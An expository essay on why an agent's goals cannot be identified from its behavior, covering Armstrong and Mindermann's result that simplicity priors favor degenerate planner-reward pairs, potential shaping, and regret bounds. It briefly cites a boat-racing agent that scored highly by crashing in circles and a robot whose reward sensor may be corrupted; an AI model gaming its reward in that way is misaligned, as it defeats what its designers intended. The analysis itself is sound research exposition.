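# Simplicity priors and the non-identifiability of goals from observed behavior

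## Policies, goals and description length

Goals are non-identifiable from behavior when several different goals would explain everything an agent does equally well. A man who loses to his daughter at chess every week may be trying to win and playing badly, or trying to lose and doing it well, and his moves alone fit both explanations. The usual remedy is to prefer the simplest explanation that fits the facts. A simplicity prior formalizes this preference by giving shorter descriptions more probability before any evidence is in. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argued that this remedy does not work in inverse reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that infers what an agent wants from what it does.

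### Policies, reward functions and planners

The formal setting is a Markov decision process, the standard model of step-by-step decisions. At each step the agent is in some situation, called a state, and takes one of the available actions. It then moves to the next state with a probability that depends only on the current state and the action.

A policy, written π, is a complete rule that specifies which action the agent takes in each situation, including situations it has never met. A film of someone's week therefore shows only part of their policy. Armstrong and Mindermann deliberately set this gap aside by assuming an observer who already knows the whole policy and the whole environment, and so can learn nothing more by watching. Any remaining uncertainty about the agent's goals is therefore not due to a shortage of data.

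A reward function, R, represents what the agent wants by giving an immediate score to each combination of situation and action. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) distinguishes this score from the value of a situation, which is the total reward the agent can expect from then on. A situation can score badly now and still be valuable because good ones usually follow it, as when a chess player gives up a queen to force checkmate.

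Something therefore has to get the agent from its reward function to its actions, and that something is the planner, written p. A planner is a function that takes in a reward function and returns a policy. It contains all the agent's skill, errors and biases. An ideal planner returns the best possible policy for whatever reward function it receives. A human planner forgets things, looks only a few moves ahead and weighs losses more heavily than gains. The relation between the three objects is

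p(R) = π

and a planner and a reward function that satisfy it for the observed policy form a compatible pair. The chess-playing father has at least two. In one, R favors winning and p is a weak player's planner; in the other, R favors losing and p is a strong player's. Each returns exactly the same moves. The intended pair is the compatible pair that people would judge a reasonable account of the agent's wants and errors, and a good deal of the later argument turns on how little the equation does to single it out. Some compatible pairs are even degenerate, in that they put the whole policy into the planner or the whole policy into the reward, and so explain nothing.

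### Why anyone wants the reward

In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies a reward function, and the system finds a policy that scores well on it by trial and error. The reward is easy to specify in chess, where a win can count 1, a draw 0 and a loss −1. Outside games, it is often unclear what the reward function should be. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, repeat an example from the earlier literature in which a programmer wants to train a robot to scramble an egg, but reinforcement learning offers no guidance on which reward function would do so. A plausible reward function can also produce the wrong behavior. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a boat-racing game in which the trained system never finished the course because it earned a high score by crashing round in circles.

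In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell described inverse reinforcement learning as the task of extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behavior. According to Rawat and Rust, Ng and Russell wanted to use it to model how humans and animals learn, and to obtain a reward function from which a machine could learn to act well in the same domain.

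Imitation learning skips the reward and copies the behavior. It treats the demonstrator's choices as labeled examples and fits a policy to them, without assuming that the demonstrator was pursuing anything. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) points out that even a slight change in the environment, such as more noise in how actions play out, will probably make a copied policy unusable, because there is no straightforward way to revise it. The reward function still applies after the change, so a planner can use it to compute a new policy. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) draws the same contrast between a policy tied to its training conditions and a reward that can "in principle" transfer to others. That qualification is fair because a reward transfers well only if it is the right one, and this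 paper too describes the inference as ill-posed.

The other reason to infer a reward function rather than a policy is that it can be much shorter to describe. Ng and Russell called the reward function "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task", a line quoted in The Gradient's *Learning from humans*. A driver's full policy would need an entry for every arrangement of traffic, while a description of what the driver wants might fit on a page. Armstrong and Mindermann add that a system that knows what people are trying to achieve might outperform them, while one that imitates them cannot be expected to.

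The method already works at scale. Rawat and Rust describe what they believe is its largest published application, in which Google fitted a route-preference function with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips on Google Maps. The resulting recommendations improved route quality by 16 to 24 percent.

Ng and Russell's version of the task assumes optimal behavior, which fixes the planner p and leaves only R unknown. Later methods mostly relax this assumption to "noisily optimal" behavior, meaning that the agent picks better actions more often than worse ones and its mistakes are random. But people err in systematic ways, and an observer who allows for this has to find both p and R from a single equation.

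### Action rules and outcome targets

In everyday speech, "goal" can mean either an action rule or an outcome target, and the question of whether goals can be identified from observed behavior depends on distinguishing the two. An action rule is a disposition to act in a certain way in a certain kind of situation, whatever the result. An outcome target is a goal defined by a state of the world to be brought about, whatever actions that takes. Someone who waters a houseplant every Monday may be following a rule to water it on Mondays, or she may be trying to keep it alive.

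Suppose a woman waters her plant every Monday. She may be following a rule to water it on Mondays, or she may have a target, such as keeping the plant healthy. During an ordinary winter, nobody could tell which, because both lead to the same behavior. If her flatmate has already watered the plant one week, she waters it again under the rule but leaves it alone under the target. In a heat wave, the target has her watering on Thursday too. It may also lead her to move the pot, buy fertilizer, or shut the flatmate's cat out of the room, though she did none of these things on earlier Mondays.

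The outcome target also requires a world model, the agent's internal model of what its actions lead to. She can't use the target "a living plant" to choose an action until she has some idea of what water, sun and cats do to plants. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* treats such a model as an optional part of a learning system, useful for evaluating actions before carrying them out. An agent that only follows action rules can manage without one.

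A reward function can express a goal of acting in a certain way or a goal of reaching an outcome. It scores combinations of situation and action, so it can reward watering a plant on Mondays as easily as keeping it healthy. Finding a reward function that fits an agent's behavior is therefore not, by itself, evidence that the agent is pursuing an outcome.

### Description length and the simplicity prior

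To prefer the simpler of two explanations, an observer needs a measure of simplicity. The usual measure here is description length, also called Kolmogorov complexity and written K. It is the number of bits in the shortest program that outputs the object. A string of a million ones has a short description, because a program can print "1" in a loop. The results of a million coin flips almost certainly have no description much shorter than the full list. The measure applies to anything that a string can encode, including policies, reward functions and planners.

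The simplicity prior gives an object x the weight

2^(−K(x))

so that each extra bit of description halves the weight. Hutter (2006), in *On the Foundations of Universal Sequence Prediction*, presents this as a compromise between two old maxims. Epicurus advised keeping every explanation that fits the facts, and accordingly every computable hypothesis gets some weight. Occam's razor favors the simplest, which accordingly gets the most. The weights also behave like probabilities, in that they add up to at most one. To see why, imagine feeding coin flips to the computer as its program. A particular program of n bits comes up with probability 2^(−n). If the programming language is such that no valid program is the beginning of another (the usual convention), then two programs can never both come up in the same run of flips, and their probabilities cannot sum to more than one.

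Suppose now that an observer knows π and compares two compatible pairs. Both predict π with certainty, so the observation favors neither, and the odds between them stay where the prior put them:

2^(−K(p₁, R₁)) / 2^(−K(p₂, R₂)) = 2^(K(p₂, R₂) − K(p₁, R₁))

A pair that is ten bits shorter comes out 1,024 times as probable. Between compatible pairs, the prior does all the work.

The simplicity prior is well supported for prediction. Hutter gives a strong guarantee that the total expected error of a forecaster who uses it stays below a bound proportional to the description length of the true process, however long the forecasting goes on. But Hutter states that the aim in that setting is to predict the next symbol well, not to identify the process behind it. Two compatible pairs make identical predictions about the observed behavior, so the guarantee gives no basis for choosing between them.

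### How far K depends on the language

"The shortest program" means the shortest in a particular programming language, and K changes with the language. But by the invariance theorem, for any two general-purpose languages there is a constant c such that the two values of K differ by at most c bits for every object. To prove this, we write an interpreter for the second language in the first. Putting it in front of the shortest program in the second language gives a program in the first that outputs the same object. K in the first language therefore exceeds K in the second by at most the length of the interpreter, which is the same for every object. Swapping the languages gives the bound in the other direction.

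A shift of c bits in description length changes the prior by a factor of 2^c, as *The Algorithmic Regulator* (2025) notes, so the size of c matters in practice. Ferbus-Zanda and Grigorieff (2004), in *Is Randomness "native" to Computer Science?*, quote Andrei Kolmogorov's 1965 guess that reasonable languages would agree to within hundreds of bits rather than tens of thousands. A difference of hundreds of bits is negligible for an object the size of *War and Peace*, his example, but for a small object it can be as large as the description length itself. Because a change of language can shift the description lengths of two objects by up to c bits in opposite directions, the simpler object is certain to remain simpler only if the difference between them exceeds 2c bits.

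An unreasonable description language can make any object count as simple. Delahaye and Zenil (2008), in *Towards a stable definition of Kolmogorov-Chaitin complexity*, explain how to reverse the complexity order of two objects by building a language whose interpreter already contains the more complicated one and prints it when given a very short program. K does not include the complexity built into the language. Armstrong and Mindermann concede that the same method works on their own problem, since one could design a language in which the string "0" encodes the intended pair and every rival is enormously long.

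Restricting the choice to reasonable languages would require a definition of "reasonable", and none is generally accepted. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) lists the choice of language among the field's outstanding problems. There is some evidence that ordinary choices agree. Delahaye and Zenil ran all 4,096 Turing machines (idealized computers) with two internal states and two symbols, and all 256 elementary cellular automata, a different model of computation. They counted how often each model produced each three-bit string. When they grouped strings that are mirror images or inversions of one another, the groups ranked in the same order under both models. This is encouraging, but a three-bit string is far simpler than a theory of what someone wants.

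No program can compute K for every object, because that would require determining which programs eventually stop, which no general method can do. Compressing an object gives an upper limit on its description length, but a better compression may later lower that limit.

### An assistant with 64 kinds of request

The rest of the discussion uses the example of an assistant that receives 64 kinds of request (the situations) and can respond to each with one of 4 actions: answer in full, answer with a warning, ask a question, or decline. Its policy is a table with 64 lines, each of which is an action rule, such as "asked about the dose of a medicine, answer with a warning".

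Picking one of 4 responses takes 2 bits, so writing out a table of 64 responses takes 64 × 2 = 128 bits. There are 2^128 possible tables.

The assistant also has a world model, which predicts the outcome of each response to each request. The model has 64 named outcomes, one of which might be "The user knows the right dose". There are 256 combinations of request and response, so some must share an outcome. An outcome target is one of the 64 names, together with the instruction to choose responses that lead to that outcome. Specifying the name alone takes 6 bits. The world model and the procedure for consulting it have description lengths of their own, and whether to count them depends on who is giving the description and what they already have.

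All bit counts in this example are chosen for illustration, and nobody has measured them in a real system. They assume a language in which a response takes 2 bits and an outcome name takes 6, and the arithmetic holds within that language. The choice of language could outweigh counts this small, since Kolmogorov was willing to accept differences of more than 128 bits between reasonable languages.

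An observer who has the assistant's complete table and wants to infer its goal will find a great many pairs compatible with that table. Does a preference for short descriptions lead the observer to the intended pair? The assistant might also apply this preference to itself. In *Value systematization*, Richard Ngo uses the title term for the process in which an agent comes to treat its earlier values as special cases of a simpler, broader one. If the assistant compresses its own 64 action rules, does it end up with a single outcome target, and if so, which of the 64? What does it then do when a 65th kind of request arrives?

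## How many reward functions fit the same behavior

Infinitely many reward functions fit an agent's behavior even when the observer knows the agent's planner, its whole policy and its environment. In Ng and Russell's original version of the problem, where the planner is optimal, a reward function fits a policy exactly when the agent could never do better by departing from the policy for one step and then returning to it. This condition gives one inequality for each alternative action in each state. A reward function that is zero everywhere satisfies all of them, because every action then leads to the same total reward.

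In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin and Singh (2016) distinguished ambiguity that better experiments would remove from ambiguity that no experiment could. No experiment can reveal the units or zero point of a reward function. An agent that values four states at 1, 2, 3 and 4 acts exactly as it would if it valued them at 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. Multiplying all the rewards by a positive number is like switching from dollars to cents, and adding a constant gives the agent the same extra reward at each step, whatever it does. This ambiguity is harmless because both versions describe the same preferences. However, *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026) treats adding a constant as harmless only in tasks whose length is fixed or otherwise controlled. If the agent can prolong the task, a positive constant gives it a reason to do so.

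### Potential shaping

The behavior of an optimal planner reveals little about how strongly the agent prefers one thing to another. A cat that always goes out when it can might like the garden slightly better than the house, or vastly better. A softmax planner, the standard model of "noisily optimal" behavior, leaves more to go on. It gives every action some chance, so the strength of a preference shows in the proportions. The policy is now a table of probabilities, with π(a|s) for the probability of action a in state s:

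Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ E[V(s′)]

π(a|s) = exp(Q(s, a)/λ) / Σ_b exp(Q(s, b)/λ)

Q(s, a), the value of taking action a in state s, is the immediate reward plus γ times the expected value V of the next state s′. The discount factor γ is between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. V(s) is λ log Σ_b exp(Q(s, b)/λ), a smoothed version of the largest Q available in s, and λ sets the amount of noise in the agent's choices. Doubling both λ and every reward leaves the action probabilities unchanged, so the scale of the rewards and the noisiness of the agent cannot be determined separately from behavior. The rest of this discussion of softmax planners follows the usual practice of setting λ to 1.

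Rescaling and constants do not exhaust the ambiguity. Take any function Φ that assigns a number, called a potential, to each state, and change the reward function to

R̃(s, a) = R(s, a) + Φ(s) − γ E[Φ(s′)]

This is potential shaping, which adds the potential Φ(s) of the current state to the reward and subtracts the discounted potential γΦ(s′) of the next state. Along any path these terms cancel in pairs, because the γΦ(s′) subtracted at one step equals the discounted value of the Φ(s′) added at the next. Only the potential of the starting state remains. It adds the same amount to the return of every action there, so the agent's choice between them stays the same. In the softmax formula, the factor exp(Φ(s)) appears in the numerator and in every term of the denominator, so it cancels.

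A cat with two states, indoors and outdoors, shows how different the shaped reward can look from the original. Every minute, the cat either stays where it is or goes through the cat flap. The original reward is 1 for each minute that begins outdoors and 0 for each one that begins indoors. The potential is −2 outdoors and 0 indoors, and γ is 1/2.

| State and action | Garden reward R | Φ(s) | −½Φ(s′) | Shaped reward R̃ |
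|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indoors, stay in | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Indoors, go out | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Outdoors, stay out | 1 | −2 | 1 | 0 |
| Outdoors, come in | 1 | −2 | 0 | −1 |

The garden reward describes a cat that likes being outdoors, while the shaped reward describes a cat that doesn't care where it is but enjoys going out through the flap and dislikes coming back in.

The two cats behave identically, each choosing the garden 62 percent of the time from either state. Both states offer the same two destinations, so under the garden reward being outdoors is worth exactly 1 more than being indoors. Discounting halves that difference, so ending the minute outdoors is better by 0.5 from either state. Under the shaped reward, being outdoors is worth 1 less than being indoors. Going out earns 1 now but lowers discounted future value by 0.5, which again leaves an advantage of 0.5. For a cat already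 outdoors, staying avoids a loss of 1 and lowers discounted future value by 0.5, so the advantage is the same. A softmax planner turns an advantage of 0.5 into a probability of e^0.5/(1 + e^0.5), or 62 percent.

### Nothing else is ambiguous when the planner is softmax

Two reward functions give the same softmax policy in a given environment if and only if they differ by potential shaping. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* (Kang, 2026) traces this theorem to the economists Magnac and Thesmar, who proved it in 2002 for models of how people make a series of choices. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) gives the corresponding result for reinforcement learning.

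The cancellation above proves the "if" half. The other half takes only a little algebra. The softmax formula rearranges to Q(s, a) = V(s) + log π(a|s). If R₁ and R₂ produce the same π, the log terms agree, so Q₁ and Q₂ differ by V₁(s) − V₂(s), a number that depends on the state alone. Call it Φ(s). The immediate reward is Q(s, a) − γ E[V(s′)], and subtracting one reward function from the other gives

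R₁(s, a) − R₂(s, a) = Φ(s) − γ E[Φ(s′)]

which is the shaping formula.

Cao and colleagues also measure the gap by counting. With n states and k actions, a reward function consists of n × k numbers. The policy supplies only n × (k − 1) independent numbers, because the probabilities in each state must add up to one. That leaves n numbers free, one potential for each state. For the assistant with 64 kinds of request and 4 responses, a reward function has 256 entries. Behavior determines 192 of these and leaves 64 open, however much data is collected. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) uses the shaping formula to show that an algorithm searching for the best-fitting reward function will fit the data equally well with any member of the family.

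Which reward functions fit the same behavior depends on the planner. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the exact ambiguity for three common planners. For two noisy planners, behavior stays the same under potential shaping, moving reward between possible next states without changing the average, or both. For an optimal planner, it stays the same under any change that preserves which actions are best, which is a wider class. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) extends the identifiability results for noisy planners from finite lists of states and actions to continuous ones, such as the position of a robot arm.

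### A reward for acting as the policy acts

One member of the family deserves special attention. Let the reward for taking action a in state s be log π(a|s), the logarithm of the probability with which the agent already takes it. This reward function refers to no outcome at all. It gives a higher score to what the agent usually does and a lower score to what it seldom does. Three lines verify that it reproduces the policy, starting from the guess that V is zero in every state:

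1. With V = 0, the future adds nothing, so Q(s, a) = log π(a|s).
2. Then V(s) = log Σ_a exp(log π(a|s)) = log Σ_a π(a|s) = log 1 = 0, which confirms the guess.
3. The softmax of Q is exp(log π(a|s)) / 1 = π(a|s).

By the theorem, log π must then be a shaped version of the true reward function, whatever that is. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus, 2026) shows that the potential linking them is Φ = −V, where V is the value function of the true reward. For the cat, log π is −0.47 for any choice that leads to the garden and −0.97 for any choice that leads to the house. A cat with this reward has a habit and no interest in gardens or flaps, but it behaves exactly like the other two.

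A reward on actions and a reward on outcomes can therefore be indistinguishable even to an observer who knows the planner. Suppose the assistant's actual goal is for the user to know the right dose, and it pursues this goal with a softmax planner. The observer could equally well describe its goal as answering dose questions with a warning about as often as it does. Rawat and Rust call the reward log π a "trivial estimator" because anyone can write it down from the policy without inferring anything. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that a standard form of inverse reinforcement learning, when it searches only among rewards of this form, is the same problem as fitting the policy directly by maximum likelihood, which is imitation learning.

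The trivial answer, log π, is good enough for some purposes. Van der Laan and colleagues prove that it gives the same difference in value between any two policies as the true reward function, provided the environment and the discount factor stay the same. Shaping adds the same amount to the value of every policy, so that amount cancels when two policies are compared. Someone who wanted to improve on the cat's performance could therefore use log π and would correctly conclude that the cat should go out every time.

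The difference shows when the environment changes. Suppose the owner starts carrying the cat indoors after every minute it spends in the garden, whether it tried to stay out or not. Both of its outdoor choices now lead to the same place, so they differ only in their immediate rewards. The cat that likes being outdoors gets 1 either way and tries to stay out 50 percent of the time. The cat that dislikes coming in through the flap gets 1 more for trying to stay out, and does so 73 percent of the time. The cat with the log π reward still tries to stay out 62 percent of the time. It would do so in any environment with the same states and actions, because the three lines above don't depend on where an action leads, so with this planner log π is just an action rule written as a reward function.

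### What more environments can settle

The altered household also suggests that watching the same agent under different conditions can help identify its rewards. If the cat tries to stay out half the time once the owner starts carrying it in, only the garden reward, of the three, still fits. The cat's behavior in the two households together determines all four of its rewards up to a constant.

Cao and colleagues prove a general version of this. Observing behavior in two sufficiently different environments, or in some settings under two discount factors in one environment, is enough to determine the reward function up to a constant. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains when two environments are not different enough. The ambiguity remains if one potential in the first environment and another in the second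 would turn the true reward function into the same wrong one, since that function would fit the behavior in both. Environments that barely avoid this condition are of limited use because the observer estimates the choice probabilities from finite data, and small errors in those estimates can become large errors in the reward.

Amin and Singh showed how much experiments can reveal about an optimal planner's reward if the experimenter can set up any environment. They assume that the reward depends only on the state. The experimenter first pairs off the states and lets the agent choose between the members of each pair, repeating this with the chosen states until only the best is left, and finds the worst state in the same way. For each remaining state, the agent then chooses between having that state for certain and taking a gamble with probability α of the worst state and 1 − α of the best.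 The value of α at which the agent switches gives the worth of the state on a scale from worst to best. Each experiment halves the remaining possibilities and can test many states at once, so the number of experiments grows only with the logarithm of the number of states.

Real experimenters have less freedom, and Amin and Singh also simulated an agent in a 10-by-10 grid where the experimenter could only build walls. One square was worth 10, five were worth 1 and the rest nothing. They tried many mazes one at a time, with several settings of a standard method for choosing among the reward functions that fit. Even the best combination of maze and setting had an error of more than 5. In their example of the difficulty, an agent always takes the shortest route to a square x. It may also value a second square y that lies on one of those routes, but its behavior in this first maze can't reveal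 that. A later maze with x at least 11 steps away and y at most 4 can reveal it, because the agent then goes to y instead of x.

How much an observer can learn about a reward from one environment depends on which trajectories that environment allows. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) gives an example of two grids with the same features in different layouts. Teaching in one grid yields a reward that works in both, while teaching in the other yields a reward with errors that appear only when it is used in the first. There is a good case for treating this part of the problem as practical, because an observer with a known planner and a varied enough set of environments can recover everything about the reward that matters to behavior.

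### When the planner is unknown too

That conclusion depends on knowing the planner, and nobody has a complete account of how people turn what they want into what they do. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore ask what behavior reveals when the planner p and the reward function R are both unknown. Their first theorem is that for every policy π and every R, there is a planner p with p(R) = π.

The proof takes one construction and is trivial, as Armstrong and Mindermann say. Let p be the planner that returns π whatever reward function it receives. Then p(R) = π for every reward function R. Since π was arbitrary, every reward function belongs to some compatible pair whatever the policy, and observation rules out none of them. The cat could love the garden, hate it, or care only about something unrelated to it.

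Even if planners that ignore their input are excluded as not really planners, an observer still cannot infer the reward function from the policy. One remaining planner returns π when given R and the optimal policy when given any other reward function. This planner responds to its input and is perfectly rational except when given R, yet it still pairs R with π. To exclude it as well, the observer needs some view about which planners are reasonable, and that view cannot be derived from the policy. Compatibility restricts the planner very little, because any planner that can return π is compatible with it under some reward function.

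When the planner is unknown, observing the agent in more environments no longer helps, because differences in behavior can be explained by the planner instead of the reward. Policies recorded in a hundred environments are equivalent to one long policy in a larger environment, where each state also carries a label for the environment it belongs to, so the theorem still applies. When the planner was known, a cat that tried to stay in the garden only half the time after its owner intervened had to like being outdoors, but now it may equally hate coming in through the flap and get muddled when someone picks it up. The methods of Amin and Singh and of Cao and colleagues work by assuming that the agent plans in the same known way everywhere, so that any change in behavior must come from the reward.

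The same gap appears in probabilistic terms. To update on the policy, an observer needs the probability of seeing π if the reward function is R. That is a sum over planners,

P(π | R) = Σ_p P(π | R, p) P(p)

and it has no value until someone supplies P(p), the prior probability of each planner. Armstrong and Mindermann compare the situation to David Hume's claim that no statement about what ought to be follows from statements about what is. Here the agent's behavior is the "is" and its reward function is the "ought".

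### The cost of acting on the wrong reward

An unidentified reward function might do no harm if all the candidates recommended roughly the same course of action. To show that they do not, Armstrong and Mindermann use a bound from Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*. It concerns regret, the amount by which a policy falls short of the best available one:

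Reg(π, R)(s) = V*_R(s) − V^π_R(s)

Here V*_R(s) is the most that any policy can expect to earn from state s under R, and V^π_R(s) is what π can expect to earn. In this part of the argument π is the policy of whoever acts on the agent's behalf, such as a machine built to serve it. The bound is that for every π,

max_R Reg(π, R)(s) ≥ ½ max_{π′, R} Reg(π′, R)(s)

The proof pairs each reward function with its negative. Take the R with the largest gap in value between its best and worst policies, and call those values M and m. The difference M − m is then the largest possible regret under any reward function. The chosen policy π has some value x between m and M, so its regret under R is M − x. Under −R the order reverses, so the best policy has value −m and π has value −x, for a regret of x − m. These two regrets add up to M − m whatever x is, so at least one of them is half of M − m or more.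 By the first theorem, behavior is compatible with both R and −R, so we cannot determine from it which one applies.

Everitt and colleagues proved the bound for a robot that observes its rewards through a faulty channel. In their example, a house robot gets the maximum reading while standing in the shower. The shower may have short-circuited its sensor, or that reading may be correct and the one it gets for baking cakes may be faulty. Without some assumption about how readings can go wrong, the robot has no basis for choosing between these explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann replaced the readings with human behavior, treating it as a signal of what people want that the unknown planner has corrupted.

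Suppose the cat's owner infers that the cat likes the garden and puts it out every morning. If the cat dislikes the garden as much as she thinks it likes it, her plan is the worst one available, because maximizing a reward function minimizes its negative. She could hedge by alternating between garden and house. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) analyzes a similar case with two states, where the reward is for being in one state or for being in the other. Alternating loses half of the attainable value under either reward, and no policy has a smaller worst-case loss.

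The bound describes the worst case, which may be unlikely. An owner who has good reason to think that cats seldom go where they hate to be can put the cat out without worry. But her reason is a belief about the planner, which she can't have inferred from the cat's policy alone. Results of this type usually weaken once some hypotheses get more prior weight than others, and the simplicity prior is the obvious way to assign the weights.

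## Why the shortest descriptions include degenerate ones

A simplicity prior ranks compatible pairs by length, so it helps an observer only if the pairs near the top are sensible accounts of the agent. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that, in any reasonable programming language, three pairs nobody would accept rank near the top. They call this surprising because favoring short hypotheses is the usual way around No Free Lunch theorems, which show that an observer without assumptions learns nothing.

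### Three pairs that explain nothing

An observer who knows the policy π can build each of these degenerate pairs directly from it.

The indifferent pair, (p_π, 0), encodes the whole policy in the planner. The planner p_π, from the proof of the first theorem, returns π regardless of the reward. The reward function gives 0 to every action in every state, so the agent has no preferences.

The greedy pair, (p_g, R_π), puts the whole policy into the reward. The greedy planner p_g ignores the future and takes whichever action has the highest immediate reward:

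p_g(R)(s) = argmax_a R(s, a)

The reward function R_π gives 1 to the action π takes in each state and 0 to every other action. Under R_π, the agent's only goal is to take the actions it already takes, much like the cat with the log π reward.

The anti-greedy pair, (−p_g, −R_π), is the greedy pair with both signs reversed. For any planner p, Armstrong and Mindermann define −p as the planner that treats each reward function as if it were its negative:

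(−p)(R) = p(−R)

The anti-greedy planner takes the action with the lowest immediate reward. Under this description, the agent's only goal is to act differently from how it does, and it never achieves that goal.

One line of the assistant's table illustrates why all three are compatible. When asked about the dose of a medicine, the assistant answers with a warning. The indifferent planner returns that response regardless of the reward. Under R_π, the warning scores 1 and the other three responses score 0, so the greedy planner picks the warning. Under −R_π, the warning scores −1 and the others score 0, so the anti-greedy planner, which picks the lowest score, also picks the warning. The other 63 lines work the same way.

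A perfect long-term planner, like the greedy one, would return π when given R_π, because following π earns 1 at every step. That is the most any step can give, so no later step can make up for a departure from π. An observer can therefore describe any agent as perfectly rational by treating each of its mistakes as something it wanted to do. For example, if a woman leaves her keys in the front door every Friday evening, the observer can say that she wanted to leave them there.

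None of these rewards would be useful to a machine trying to help the agent. With a reward of zero, all plans are equally good. With R_π, the best plan is to keep the agent doing what it already does, and with −R_π, the best plan is to stop the agent from doing any of it.

### Turning any compatible pair into a degenerate one

Adding a little code to a program that outputs some compatible pair turns it into one that outputs any of the degenerate pairs. Armstrong and Mindermann show this by breaking the conversion into six basic operations.

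| Operation | Starts from | Produces |
|---|---|---|
| f₁ | a planner p | the pair (p, 0) |
| f₂ | a reward function R | the pair (p_g, R) |
| f₃ | a pair (p, R) | the policy p(R) |
| f₄ | a pair (p, R) | the pair (−p, −R) |
| f₅ | a policy π | the indifferent planner p_π |
| f₆ | a policy π | the reward function R_π |

Each operation should take little code. f₃ applies a planner to a reward function, f₁ attaches a constant, and f₄ inserts two minus signs. The longest part is probably the greedy planner in f₂, which needs a loop over the actions, a comparison with the best score so far, and a variable to store the best action.

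Chaining the operations gives four conversions. F₁ runs the pair to get π, turns π into an indifferent planner and attaches the zero reward. F₂ runs the pair to get π, turns π into R_π and attaches the greedy planner. F₃ does the same as F₂ and then reverses both signs. F₄ only reverses the signs of the original pair. F₁, F₂ and F₃ produce the same three degenerate pairs whichever compatible pair they start from, because they use only π from it.

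### Which languages count as reasonable

How much the conversions cost depends on the language. Armstrong and Mindermann define the F-complexity of a language as the largest increase in description length that any of the four conversions causes, over all pairs:

max K(Fᵢ(p, R)) − K(p, R)

A language's F-complexity can't be negative. Reversing the signs twice restores the original pair, so if a reversal shortens one pair's description, it must lengthen another's by the same amount. A language is c-reasonable if its F-complexity is at most c bits.

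The definition excludes the trick language that encodes the intended pair as "0" unless c is enormous, because in that language F₁ turns a one-symbol program into an enormous one. The definition also does not require a general account of what makes a programming language natural. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* suggests that it is easier to argue for a natural way of encoding programs than for a natural machine to run them. A language is c-reasonable as long as four particular conversions add little to the length of a program.

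Every ordinary general-purpose language meets the condition for some value of c. The invariance theorem, as stated in *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025), covers any machine, including one that runs a program for a pair and then applies F₁ to the result. A general-purpose language can imitate that machine by adding a fixed number of bits to the program, whatever the pair. The size of c remains open, and Armstrong and Mindermann give no number. They call a language reasonable if its c is one "we feel is intuitively low enough".

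### The proof, and what it borrows

Let (p*, R*) be the shortest compatible pair, and call its length m. The proof then takes two steps.

1. F₁, F₂ and F₃ convert (p*, R*) into the three degenerate pairs. In a c-reasonable language, each conversion adds at most c bits, so each degenerate pair has length at most m + c.
2. Each degenerate pair is itself compatible with π, and no compatible pair is shorter than m.

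Together these give

m ≤ K(degenerate pair) ≤ m + c

which is Armstrong and Mindermann's Proposition 7.

The program for the degenerate pair in this proof runs the program for (p*, R*) as a subroutine and repackages the resulting policy. The proof therefore shows that the degenerate pairs are nearly as short as the shortest pair, but not that they are shorter than the intended pair. If the intended pair is the shortest, the degenerate pairs can at best tie with it. They are certain to be shorter only if the intended pair is more than c bits longer than the shortest, which Armstrong and Mindermann argue separately and their critics dispute.

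Armstrong's *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever…* gives a shorter version of the theorem, in which complexity can move between the reward and the planner without raising the pair's total complexity by more than a constant.

A difference of c bits can leave two descriptions "of comparable complexity", in Armstrong and Mindermann's phrase, but with very different probabilities under a simplicity prior. For example, a 40-character line of code takes 320 bits at 8 bits per character. That is tiny next to a program for everything a person would do in every situation, but a difference of 320 bits makes the shorter pair 2^320 times as probable.

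An earlier version of Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), *Impossibility of deducing preferences and rationality from human policy*, contains a different form of the theorem. It showed that the degenerate pairs were at most a few constants longer than the policy. Because only so many programs could be that short, the degenerate pairs were among the simplest small fraction of any large enough collection of compatible pairs. A conference reviewer pointed out that this bound grows exponentially with the constant, that the constant might be large because it has to satisfy several inequalities at once, and that the paper ought to put a limit on it. The reviewer still expected the central claim to survive. The published theorem drops the counting and is easier to read, but it does not resolve the objection about the constant's size.

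### The same reward with the opposite sign

The conversion F₄ yields a further result, Proposition 8, that applies to every compatible pair and not only to the shortest. If (p, R) is compatible, so is (−p, −R), since

(−p)(−R) = p(−(−R)) = p(R) = π

In a c-reasonable language, reversing the signs adds at most c bits in either direction, so the two lengths differ by at most c. Even if an observer found the intended pair, there would be another of about the same length in which the agent wants the exact opposite.

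One explanation for the father who loses to his daughter at chess was that he wants to win and plays badly. His behavior also fits a father who wants to lose but always plans, though not very well, for the opposite of what he wants. This second explanation is a ridiculous account of a person, but it is only two minus signs longer than the first, which most people would give: one minus sign reverses the goal and the other reverses the planning.

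A degenerate planner-reward pair can even be shorter than the sensible one. The behavior of a commuter who always takes the fastest route fits both a planner that maximizes the reward "minus travel time" and a planner that minimizes the reward "travel time". In a language that has commands for both maximizing and minimizing, the second pair is shorter by one minus sign. Engineers often write problems this way, which is harmless as long as they remember that the number is a cost. But in the planner-and-reward formalism, R stands for what the agent wants, so the shorter pair, taken literally, describes a commuter who wants a slow journey and never gets one. A navigation system that maximized this reward would send her by the slowest route.

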